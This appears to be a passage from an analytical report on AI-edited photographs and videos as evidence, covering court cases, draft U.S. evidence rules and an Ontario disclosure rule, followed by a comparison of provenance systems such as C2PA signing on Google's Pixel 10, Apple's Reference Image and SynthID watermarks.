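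Having several videos mattered more than having one good video. If a skilled faker had a 1 in 20 chance of getting any one video past the experts, three separate fakers would all succeed only once in 8,000 attempts. Their videos, made to look filmed from different positions, would also have to match on where the man in the grey coat stood and when he took the gun. But this calculation assumes the videos have separate sources. One person who faked all three could reuse the same trick, and the chance might stay close to 1 in 20. Rini makes a similar point about a Trump campaign manager accused in 2016 of grabbing a reporter. Two videos from different angles settled the matter, partly because nobody thought anyone could fake them overnight, an assumption that is less safe now.

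Habgood-Coote's account is more useful here, because people have to establish that the sources are separate. Thompson looked for a copy of the pink-coated woman's video that nobody seemed to have enhanced, since brightened and sharpened versions were widespread. News organisations authenticated the footage, and *The New York Times* found witnesses whose accounts agreed with it. This checking follows the rules of a practice, but the altered still spread furthest among people outside that practice, such as a senator's staff and users of X. Some of them felt bound by similar norms once others objected. Durbin's office and the Utah sheriff corrected themselves, but Burley mostly defended her choice of words.

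The search for Good's killer also supports his argument. No video could correct the invented face, because no camera had recorded the real one. Reporters found the agent's name by comparing officials' statements with a court document, so they were checking one kind of testimony against another.

Social practices explain why people could rely on the Minneapolis videos, but those practices would have achieved much less in the Pretti case if nobody had been filming. Careful reporters would have had only the government's statement and the accounts of some frightened witnesses, and could not have seen the agent take the gun. Rini notes that phone videos have sometimes allowed Black Americans to prove police brutality to people who would not have taken their word for it.

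Several clear videos settled only some of the questions about the deaths. Federal prosecutors withheld key evidence about both deaths from Minnesota investigators until July 2026, according to WPLG's *Feds turn over evidence in Renee Good and Alex Pretti killings* (2026). In August, Pretti's father told MPR News that "The videos are pretty clear" but that the family wanted accountability (*Alex Pretti's parents, sister call for accountability*, 2026). On 27 October, his parents were still pressing federal authorities to share their evidence, according to Keller and Thompson's *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence* (2026).

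## Washington v. Puloka and edited images in court

Almost two years before the shootings in Minneapolis, a judge in King County, Washington, had to decide whether jurors in a murder trial could watch an AI-enhanced video. The defendant, Joshua Puloka, had killed three people during a confrontation at a bar in 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he said he had tried to calm things down, had eventually fired in self-defence, and had not meant to kill anyone.

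### Ten seconds of phone video

A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes the footage as blurry and low in resolution. The court had already admitted the original, but the defence also wanted to show a version that its expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had made with Topaz Video AI, a program that sharpens and enlarges video, and Adobe Premiere Pro, a standard editing program. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that he justified the enhancement by citing the original's low resolution, motion blur and fuzzy images.

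The prosecution's expert, the forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks, said the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals. Any enlargement adds pixels, so the increase alone is weak evidence against the enhancement. His more serious objections were that the enhanced frames contained detail absent from the originals, that this changed the meaning of parts of the video, and that no forensic video expert had reviewed the method. Racherbaeumer, whose background was in creative video production, admitted that he did not know what videos the developers had trained the software on or whether it used generative AI.

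Washington's courts judge new scientific methods by the Frye test, named after a 1923 case. A method passes if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that although film-makers use Topaz widely, the judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. That seems right, because a jury needs to know what the camera recorded, whether or not the footage looks good enough for a film-maker.

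Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on 29 March 2024. He wrote that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", as quoted by Gizmodo. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) also quotes his concerns that the video would muddle eyewitness testimony and could cause a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software.

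There were reasons to let the jury see the enhanced video. Puloka faced three murder charges, the original would have been there for comparison, and the prosecution could have questioned his expert in front of the jury. But jurors who have seen a crisp hand may find it hard to treat it as a smudge again, even though the added detail was a guess, as in the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti.

The decision comes from one trial court and does not bind others. It leaves people free to brighten or enlarge a video by methods that forensic analysts accept. The original video had already been processed, since an iPhone reduces noise and sharpens video before saving it, and Duane Morris adds that this clip came from Snapchat. "Unaltered" here meant that nobody had changed the clip since then.

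### Pinch-to-zoom in the Rittenhouse trial

A much weaker objection had succeeded in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in November 2021. Kyle Rittenhouse was on trial for shooting three men, two of them fatally, during unrest in the city. The prosecutor, Thomas Binger, wanted to enlarge a video of one shooting using pinch-to-zoom on an iPad. The defence lawyer Mark Richards objected that the iPad used artificial intelligence, or what he called "logarithms", to create what it believed was happening.

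Judge Bruce Schroeder said the prosecution had to show that zooming would not alter the picture, and gave prosecutors a short break to find an expert. They could not find one in time, so the jury watched the video on a bigger screen without zooming in. Later in the trial, the judge admitted an enlarged image after a state crime laboratory analyst explained how he had made it.

Richards was right that enlarging a picture creates pixels. Conventional software does this by interpolation, calculating each new pixel from its neighbours. If one pixel has a brightness of 100 and the next has 140, a new pixel halfway between them gets 120. This can blur an edge or shift it slightly, which could matter in a dispute about where a rifle was pointing. But anyone with the formula can check the result, and the result doesn't depend on what rifles usually look like. Topaz's output depended on its training,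 which neither expert could examine.

The two judges also required different amounts of evidence before doubting a picture. McCullough had an expert's comparison of the two versions and testimony about the method, whereas Schroeder had only a lawyer's suspicion. If suspicion alone is enough, a lawyer can object to almost any digital picture and force the other side to find an expert at short notice.

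### How an ordinary photograph gets into evidence

A party offering a photograph as evidence in an American federal court must authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party must present enough evidence to support a finding that the photograph is what the party says it is. A judge who thinks a picture is probably fake should still find it authenticated if a reasonable jury could conclude that it is genuine.

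Authenticating a photograph in court usually takes about a minute. A lawyer shows it to someone who knows the place, not necessarily the photographer, and asks whether it fairly and accurately shows the scene as it was that day. A yes is normally enough. The other side can then question the witness and argue to the jury that the picture misleads. When nobody saw the scene, as with a security camera in an empty shop, a party can instead show that the camera system produces accurate results.

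Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports, citing Hany Farid, that judges often required the negatives or scrutinised the timestamps when photographs and video were new as evidence. A lawyer could compare a retouched print with the negative, which was the film exposed in the camera. The nearest equivalent on a phone is the file from before any later edit, but Rule 901 doesn't require anyone to produce it if a witness vouches for the picture.

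### A witness who has learned the scene from the picture

Suppose Ana photographs two friends outside a café. That evening her phone's photo app suggests tidying the background. She accepts, and the app erases a man standing in the doorway behind them. She likes the picture, makes it her wallpaper, and sees it many times a day for the next eight months.

A minute after Ana took the photograph, a fight broke out outside the café. The police charged a customer named Leo, who says a man in the doorway threw the first punch. At the trial, the prosecutor shows Ana her photograph and asks whether it fairly and accurately depicts the scene. She says it does, and adds that she doesn't remember anyone in the doorway. She is sincere, and the court admits the photograph under Rule 901.

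The jury now seems to have two pieces of evidence that the doorway was empty. But Ana vouches for the photograph from memory, and her memory may come from the photograph. The effect on the odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{photo} \mid \text{no man})}{P(\text{photo} \mid \text{man})} \times \frac{P(\text{testimony} \mid \text{photo, no man})}{P(\text{testimony} \mid \text{photo, man})}$$

Suppose a juror starts with even odds that the doorway was empty, and thinks there was a 1 in 10 chance that an app would have erased a man who was there. The photograph of an empty doorway then multiplies the odds that it was empty by ten. If the juror also thinks a witness would have forgotten such a man one time in four, Ana's testimony seems to multiply the odds by four, which makes the juror 98% sure. But if Ana, after months with this picture, would give the same testimony whether or not the man had been there,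 her testimony shouldn't change the odds, and the juror should be only 91% sure. A juror who never considers that an app might have erased someone will be even more confident that the doorway was empty.

Evidence supports some of this story. Phone apps can erase people convincingly, and the rule itself sets a low legal standard. The MIT experiment with edited images and the museum study also found that pictures people see later can make them misremember what they saw earlier.

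The rest is inference, because nobody has tested whether someone who was present at a scene forgets a bystander after months of looking at an edited picture, or how soon people forget that they approved an edit. Ana may also never have noticed the man, or may have forgotten him regardless of the edit, though an unedited photograph would have reminded her. Nobody knows how often any of this happens in real trials, and a lawyer would have little reason to suspect it.

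Exhibits have always been able to influence a witness's memory, but an unedited photograph usually pulls it towards what was there. Lawyers could easily reduce the risk from an edited one by asking Ana to describe the doorway before showing her the picture, and by asking for the earliest version of the file. Other people's photographs of the same street would be a better check than her confidence.

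### Mendones and an obvious fake

Courts have paid much more attention to deliberate fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos that appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas, supporting their case. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitches in one of the videos.

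The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) quotes her reasoning in the papers for its May meeting. She compared two of the videos with a third and found that the accent, gestures and facial expressions belonged to a different person, and that the mouth movements did not match the words. She also found that somebody had inserted a man into a doorbell camera picture, because the man was in colour and the background was in black and white.

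Kolakowski dismissed the whole case to punish the plaintiffs and to deter them and others from submitting fake evidence. She still suspected some of their other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the committee, called the faked exhibits among the worst deepfakes ever. The case shows that a judge can catch a clumsy fake by looking at it carefully. That would not have helped with Ana's photograph, because the friends and the street in it were real.

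### Two draft rules

The committee has worked on two proposals. Draft Rule 901(c) would deal with suspected deepfakes. Proposed Rule 707 would cover acknowledged AI output, such as a facial recognition match, offered without an expert to explain it. The table paraphrases the current rule and the May 2026 texts from *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

| Rule | When it applies | What the party offering the item must show |
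|---|---|---|
| 901(a), in force | To any item that needs authenticating | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is |
| 901(c), draft | When the opponent presents enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated all or part of the item | That it is more likely than not authentic, in the judge's view |
| 707, draft | When a party offers AI output without an expert, and the output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it | That it will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case |

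Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later, after receiving more than 70 written comments, the committee revised the rule but did not advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee has never published 901(c) for comment and plans to hold it in reserve. In September 2026, U.S. Courts (2026) still listed both drafts as under consideration, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

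### Arguments about suspected fakes

The case against acting now is that deepfake disputes are rare. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Starling Lab (2026) reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who wrote an early article on the subject, still thinks courts have the tools they need. In an Iowa prosecution that Capra describes, for example, the appeal court dismissed a deepfake claim because the defendant had pointed to no evidence for it. The draft rule would also require such evidence.

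However, the survey counts only challenges, so it misses any fake that nobody questioned. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the rule-makers learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

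Courts also disagree about what to do. In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a family court should not have relied on videos that appeared to show an adult abusing a child. The rooms and furniture in the videos matched the real home, but the majority said such matches had become weaker authentication because most fabricated videos include real details. One dissenting judge, Madeline Singas, objected that anyone could now claim a video was a deepfake without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert. She cited the federal draft as a better model.

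The majority's point about real details is sound and applies even more strongly to edited photographs, in which nearly everything is real. But the dissent is right about the practical burden. In a Nevada lawsuit against a casino, the plaintiff alleged that someone had inserted speech into a recording, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. Answering him required sworn statements from the police and the casino, an expert report, and the judge's own viewing of the footage. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defence lawyers have begun using a "deepfake defense", the courtroom form of the liar's dividend, against real evidence.

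Draft Rule 901(c) handles both problems better than the New York decision does. An accusation without evidence would have no effect, while a well-supported one would raise the standard that the picture has to meet. Under the present rule, a court may still admit an item because one witness vouched for it, even when the opposing party presents strong evidence that it is fake. According to the draft's explanatory note, such a witness may honestly believe a fake is genuine, and this kind of testimony will not ordinarily meet the higher standard.

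That is close to Ana's situation, but the draft would help Leo only if he could first produce evidence of fabrication. Brinsa lists eight kinds of evidence that Capra proposed in September 2026, including odd metadata, a missing original file and known use of generative AI tools. Only about two of the eight concern what someone can see or hear in the item itself. A defendant who cannot examine Ana's phone may never be able to produce the evidence required.

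On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston that included Farid and Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI. Anderson said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. If she is right, disputes will depend increasingly on a file's history, which is one reason for interest in cameras that digitally sign their photographs.

### Arguments about AI output

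Rule 707 responds to a gap in the rules for experts. Under Rule 702, a human expert must show that the method behind an opinion is reliable. But a party can offer a computer's conclusion through someone who only ran the program, and it is unclear whether Rule 702 then applies. In a letter to the committee, Nicole Owens, who directs the federal defenders' office in Idaho, argued that jurors tend to see such output as neutral even when nobody knows its error rate. She added that trial judges often settle these questions without written opinions, so the problem may be more common than the few reported cases suggest. The American College of Trial Lawyers expressed support for the rule in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

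Opponents think the proposed rule is unnecessary or badly drafted. The Justice Department says existing rules are adequate, and Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant. The published version applied to "machine-generated evidence", which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) said could literally cover any computer printout. The foundation also warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, apparently by giving parties a recognised way to offer it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered a similar criticism by saying that "the status quo already allows" AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

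The revised draft deals with some of these complaints. It refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines, requires advance notice to the other side, and now ordinarily requires an expert. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The rule would not have changed the result in *Puloka*, even in a federal court. The defence there offered an expert, so Rule 702 would have applied, and an expert who did not know how the software had been trained would have struggled to meet it.

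### How the drafts fit phone photographs

Neither draft nor its note mentions phone cameras or routine photo processing. The committee had in mind outright fakes and machine output used in place of an expert, and an ordinary phone photograph is neither.

Rule 707 would probably not affect most family pictures, because a photograph of friends outside a café is not an expert opinion. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes that the version published in 2025 also exempted "simple scientific instruments", though it is debatable whether a phone that merges frames and redraws distant detail is simple. The 2026 draft does not include that exemption. A number plate sharpened by generative zoom is a harder case. If an analyst studied a blurry plate and testified that one character was an 8, a court might well treat that as expert opinion. A crisp 8 drawn by a phone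 involves the same judgement, but the jury would see only a photograph.

Draft Rule 901(c) could apply too widely or too narrowly. It covers items that generative AI fabricated "in whole or in part", and its definition of generative AI would include the models that current phones use to fill gaps and extend zoom. Read literally, the rule could let a lawyer challenge a picture because an app had invented a strip of grass at the edge. But "fabricated" also suggests a fake, and the note describes a deepfake as an "inauthentic item", so the rule might not cover a real photograph from which one man had been removed. A draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) came closer to covering such edits, since its note referred to an item that AI had "altered" so that it was no longer what the party claimed.

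Whether an edited photograph is authentic depends largely on what the party offering it claims it shows. Ana's photograph is authentic as a picture of her two friends but not as a picture of everyone outside the café. A judge could handle an edit like hers under existing rules by admitting the picture only as evidence of the two friends, but someone would first have to discover the edit.

### Ontario's disclosure rule

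Ontario is considering an approach that relies more on disclosure. Wilbur (2026) explains in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the draft rules for civil cases separate AI evidence that a party acknowledges from AI evidence that it does not. For acknowledged material, a court could require the party to identify the system, its training data and the inputs, and to support its reliability. If a court found that material was AI-generated and undisclosed, it would presume the material inadmissible.

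This gives parties a stronger reason to be open than the American draft does, and a judge would not have to decide whether an edit amounted to fabrication. But people can disclose only what they know, so someone whose phone combined several faces automatically might break the rule without realising it. Whether such a picture would count as AI-generated depends on the final wording. Justice Peter Lauwers, who led the work, expected that wording in November 2026.

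### Photographs in insurance and refund claims

Most disputed pictures never reach a judge. An insurance assessor or a shop's customer service department looks at a photograph of a dented door or a broken vase and decides whether to pay. Thomson Reuters lists manipulated photographs and fabricated receipts among the kinds of AI evidence passed off as genuine, and both are useful in such claims. The insurer Allianz UK said in 2024 that cases involving altered pictures, videos or documents had risen by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Forter, which sells fraud detection to retailers, estimated in late 2025 that the use of AI-doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% since the start of that year. Both companies benefit if the problem looks serious, since that helps Allianz justify stricter checks and Forter sell its product. Percentage rises also don't show how common the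 fraud is, and companies that look harder will find more of it. Stricter checks can also catch honest customers. Someone who uses Clean Up to remove a messy kitchen from behind a broken vase has not lied about the vase, but the picture carries the same hidden mark of AI editing as one with a relevant detail erased.

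## Signed photographs on Google's Pixel and Apple's iPhone

Phones can now record a photograph's provenance, meaning where the file came from and what was done to it. Google's Pixel 10, released in August 2025, signs every JPEG its camera app takes. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026, can sign a photograph if its owner turns on a special mode. Google's system records that a photograph was edited, while Apple's keeps a second, unalterable picture.

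### Hashes, signatures and manifests

Google uses the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members also include Adobe, Microsoft and Sony. Records that follow this standard are called Content Credentials.

Signed photographs depend on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. There are about $10^{77}$ possible codes, so in practice nobody can make a second picture with the same one.

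A forger could change a picture and calculate a new hash for it, so the phone signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that it never shares. Only the private key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

Before signing, the phone adds statements about the picture, such as when it was taken. The signed package of statements and hash is called a manifest, and it is normally stored inside the image file. To show whose key produced the signature, the manifest includes a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to, for example, a genuine copy of Google's camera app. Anybody can set up as an authority, so viewing software checks that the authority is on C2PA's trust list.

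If every check succeeds, the file has not changed since the holder of that key signed it, but the statements in the manifest could still be wrong. Google tells users of its photo app that Content Credentials can't show whether a picture is real or fake.

Editing a picture changes its hash, so the original signature no longer matches. The editing app deals with this by adding a new manifest, which contains the edited picture's hash, a list of the changes, and a hash of the old manifest. If $P_0$ is the captured picture, $P_1$ is the edited one and $H$ is the hash, the two manifests are

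$$M_0 = \text{sign}_{\text{camera}}\big(H(P_0),\ \text{captured}\big)$$

$$M_1 = \text{sign}_{\text{editor}}\big(H(P_1),\ \text{edited},\ H(M_0)\big)$$

The file keeps both $M_0$ and $M_1$, and nobody can substitute a different $M_0$ without breaking the link in $M_1$. But someone who receives only the edited picture can't recalculate $H(P_0)$ because they don't have $P_0$, so they have to trust that the editing app started from the picture the camera signed. Apple (2026) makes a similar objection to the standard, that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the record without viewers being able to tell.

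Nor does the standard stop anyone from deleting the manifests, which leaves an ordinary unsigned photograph.

### How the Pixel 10 signs a photograph

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that the Pixel's camera app signs each JPEG automatically. The description in the manifest depends on the capture mode, which matters because some modes, such as generative zoom, add invented detail.

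A security chip called the Titan M2 creates and stores the signing keys and is designed to resist attempts to extract them. Before Google's certification authority issues a certificate, the phone has to supply evidence that it is a real device running an approved version of Android, that the request came from the genuine camera app, and that the chip created the key. It also has to show how recently it received security updates.

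C2PA grades these protections, and the Pixel's camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest C2PA had defined by September 2025. The grade measures how hard it would be to steal a key or impersonate the app, not how faithfully a picture shows the scene. Google acknowledges that the system is only as secure as the phone's app and operating system, so owners have to keep both up to date.

Each picture has its own key and certificate, so no one can use the signatures to connect one picture to another. If the same key signed a holiday photograph that a woman posted under her own name and a protest photograph she posted anonymously, anyone could compare the two files and work out that she had been at the protest. Google's certificate authority also checks the phone without asking for a user account, and Google says it doesn't log internet addresses that could connect a certificate to a person.

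A picture remains valid after its certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that the phone signed it before then. Cameras usually get timestamps from a server, which requires a connection. The Pixel therefore keeps a secure clock, separate from the one its owner can change, and synchronises it whenever the phone is online. The clock keeps working offline as long as the phone stays on.

### One photograph, from the lake to a social network

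Suppose the father at the lake took his picture with a Pixel 10. When he opens it in Google Photos and scrolls to "How this was made", he finds "Media captured with a camera" and Google's name as the signer. He then removes the passing stranger with Magic Eraser. Google Photos adds a manifest, and the section now also shows "Edited with AI tools". If he had only cropped the picture, it would have shown "Edited with non-AI tools" instead.

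This summary does not show what he removed, and it also depends on the apps he uses. If he had taken the picture with an older phone that didn't sign it, Google Photos would have added a first manifest when he saved the AI edit, but nothing if he had only brightened the picture by hand. For edits made in some other companies' apps, Google Photos can report only that AI tools may have been involved.

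That evening he sends the picture to the grandmother. If he shares it through Google Photos, she can find the record in the mobile app but not on the website. If he sends it as an ordinary picture through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, the app normally makes a smaller copy and drops most of the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. Even if the manifest were kept, its hash would no longer match the recompressed file. Sending it as a document usually avoids both problems, but few people sharing a family picture would think to do that.

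The grandmother posts her copy on a social network, but it has no manifest for the network to read. If the father had uploaded his own file, the network might have read the manifest and added its own label, but it would probably have removed the manifest from the version other people could download. Networks have a good reason to remove metadata, which can include the coordinates of somebody's home. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because it is a new file.

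The C2PA standard partly addresses the removal of manifests from files. A signer can store the manifest online and hide an identifying number in the photo's pixels, which software can use to look up the manifest. But Google Photos does not read manifests stored outside the file.

Google's SynthID watermark for AI content deals with the same problem by putting a signal in the picture itself. One neural network changes the pixels too slightly to see, and another detects the resulting pattern. Engineers train the two together on cropped, resized and compressed pictures so that the pattern survives ordinary handling. Detection is probabilistic, unlike checking a signature, and the mark contains no history of the picture.

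In 2025, Google began adding its SynthID watermark to photographs edited with typed instructions, but warned that very small edits might not leave a detectable mark. Removing a distant stranger could be one such edit.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple's system separates making a "digital negative" from developing it. Apple chose this design because a sensor's raw readings don't make a viewable picture, while a hacked phone could change a finished photograph before it is signed. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, compares this to how people once settled doubts about a print by looking at the film. Sam Gregory works for the human rights group WITNESS, which has campaigned for such a camera mode for more than a decade. He also helped write guidance for C2PA, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

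When the owner turns on Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from altering the readings. It signs the readings before they leave the hardware, using a private key that it created on the production line and never releases. The phone's security chip separately signs information from outside the sensor, such as the zoom and focal length. If malicious software fed fake readings to the camera app, they would not have a valid sensor signature.

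Apple also gives an earliest and a latest possible time for each photograph. The phone collects a signed time record from Apple's servers about every 15 minutes and includes the most recent one in the negative. After the photograph, it requests another. If those records are from 14:00 and 14:09, the owner took the picture in that nine-minute window. A hiker who loses the signal at 9:00 and regains it at 17:00 can prove only that a picture was taken within those eight hours. The Pixel's clock would give that hiker an exact time, but a viewer would have to trust the clock.

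If the owner later develops the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures, confirm that the parts came from the same phone, and turn the readings into a JPEG. Apple then signs the JPEG with two methods, one of which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

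The Photos app shows this reference picture beside the main one. If the father had used an iPhone in Reference mode and removed the stranger with Clean Up, the stranger would still appear in the reference picture.

Apple advertises the result as "exactly what the camera sensor saw", which is slightly too strong because the servers still estimate two-thirds of the colour values and adjust the brightness. But these steps don't add objects, and Apple promises that outside experts can examine the software that performs them (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it.

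The feature works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) also excluded China, citing regulatory requirements. Owners in the European Union could develop and view reference images at launch but could not take pictures in Reference mode.

### Apple's other marks on edited photographs

Apple also marks AI edits in two ways that are separate from Reference mode. The older way is to record the edit in the photograph's metadata. 9to5Mac reported that Apple's Craig Federighi told an interviewer in 2024 that removing even a small detail updates the metadata so that people can check. In Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), engineers explained that the phone uses fields defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The entry depends on which AI tool the person used, and the Photos app displays it in the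 information panel.

These fields are ordinary, unsigned text. Anyone can change or delete them with free software, and a messaging app may remove them by accident. They help people remember how they edited a picture but offer little protection against deception.

Apple added the newer mark, SynthID, with iOS 27.2 on 26 October 2026, according to DoNews' *苹果 iOS 27.2 更新照片应用*. Pixel Magazine's *iOS 27.2 marca fotos editadas por IA com marca‑de‑água invisível* (2026) lists the tools that apply it: Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing in the Photos app, and the image generators Image Playground and Image Wand. Apple has promised the mark only for "most edited images", so a picture without it may still have been edited with AI.

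The SynthID watermark should survive cropping, but WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) reports that the iPhone has no way to read it. To check a picture, someone has to upload it to Google's SynthID website, according to 凤凰网's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026). A viewer would do that only if they already suspected an edit. The same article wrongly describes Reference Image as a use of SynthID. The two are easy to confuse because Apple announced them together, but SynthID marks pixels that AI tools have produced or altered, while Reference Image authenticates sensor readings.

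### A history of edits or an unaltered original

| | Content Credentials on the Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| Which photographs | Every JPEG from the camera app | Only those taken in Reference mode with the main camera |
| What the phone signs | The finished picture | The sensor's raw readings |
| What a viewer learns after an edit | What kinds of tools people used | What the picture looked like before the edit |
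| Time of capture | A timestamp from the phone's secure clock | An earliest and a latest time from Apple's servers |
| Whom the viewer has to trust | The phone, each editing app and the certification authorities | Apple |

The difference would matter to Leo, the customer charged over the fight outside the café. If Ana had used a Pixel 10, her photograph's record would have shown an AI edit, and Leo's lawyer would have had a reason to demand the earlier version. The record would not have shown the man in the doorway, but a reference picture would have if he was visible to the camera.

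But Ana was photographing two friends and had no reason to turn on a special mode. People often can't tell which of their pictures will matter, so Google's decision to sign every photo suits everyday life better. Apple's design suits someone who expects to need proof, such as a news photographer or a driver photographing a dented door for an insurer.

An original is also more useful for checking a memory. If the girl from the lake doubts that the sky was blue, a line about AI tools adds to her doubt, but only the original shows her that the sky was grey. The phone or photo library may still have it. Masud and colleagues propose storing extra data in each file, which would combine some of the strengths of both systems.

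Apple's criticism of C2PA applies only partly to the Pixel. The Pixel does sign a picture after its software has processed it, so a sufficiently compromised phone could sign something false. But Apple also objects to timestamps from a phone's general operating system, and the Pixel uses an isolated clock. Apple objects as well to records that tie pictures to a person or device, which Google's single-use certificates are meant to prevent.

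### The Nikon flaw

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make it sign a picture it had not taken. The camera can combine several exposures into one image, and the user can choose an existing file on the memory card as the starting point. Horshack chose a picture from a camera without Content Credentials and combined it with a new exposure that added almost nothing. The Z6III signed the result as its own photograph. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image.

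The camera put a valid signature on a false statement because its designers had not considered where the first exposure might come from, so he did not need to steal a key or break the cryptography. Apple's design would probably block this trick, since an imported picture would not have the sensor's signature, but it could still have flaws of its own that nobody has found.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers lost their valid credentials too. Apple can instead revoke a single reference picture or every picture from one sensor. To help find frauds, its servers use an AI model to score how closely each negative matches what Apple's hardware should produce. Apple keeps how the model works secret, which Gregory thinks is defensible because publishing the details would help forgers.

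### Photographs of screens

A much simpler trick is to display a fake on a good screen and photograph it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design. The signature would be valid because the sensor would have genuinely recorded light from the screen. The Reddit user who tested Samsung's Moon photographs also photographed a monitor, and a phone that signs its photographs would have certified that picture as a camera capture.

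Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens, though specialist camera apps have done so for some time. As another defence, Sony's cameras can record three-dimensional depth data along with a C2PA signature, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. The depth data would show that a crowd on a monitor is flat.

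Depth data would make this kind of forgery harder, but it would not expose a scene staged with actors in a real street. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) likewise notes that Apple's system can't detect staged scenes. A signature can rule out many ways of faking a picture after capture, but someone still has to ask who took it and why.

### What social networks do with the records

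In October 2025, *The Washington Post* tested how well the records reach the public. Its reporters made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people would not look.

A larger audit reached a similar result to that test of one video. The publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms that had promised to label such material, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. They missed some that were made with their own companies' AI tools. These figures are more than a year old, and laws in Europe and California have since given companies more reason to label AI content. Both audits used wholly generated material, which should be easier to label than a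 real photograph with one stranger edited out.

Labels can also wrongly suggest that a real photograph was generated by AI. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began adding the words "Made with AI" to some real photographs because their metadata recorded the use of an AI tool. Some photographers who had only removed a small blemish complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The metadata was accurate, but it did not record how much the picture had changed, so a photograph with a speck removed could get the same label as one with an invented crowd.

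### Privacy and the unsigned picture

Provenance data can endanger people who photograph the police or an army. Google's single-use certificates and Apple's shared signature prevent the public from linking two pictures to the same phone. Neither hides a photographer whose reflection appears in a window or whose name is on the account that posted the picture.

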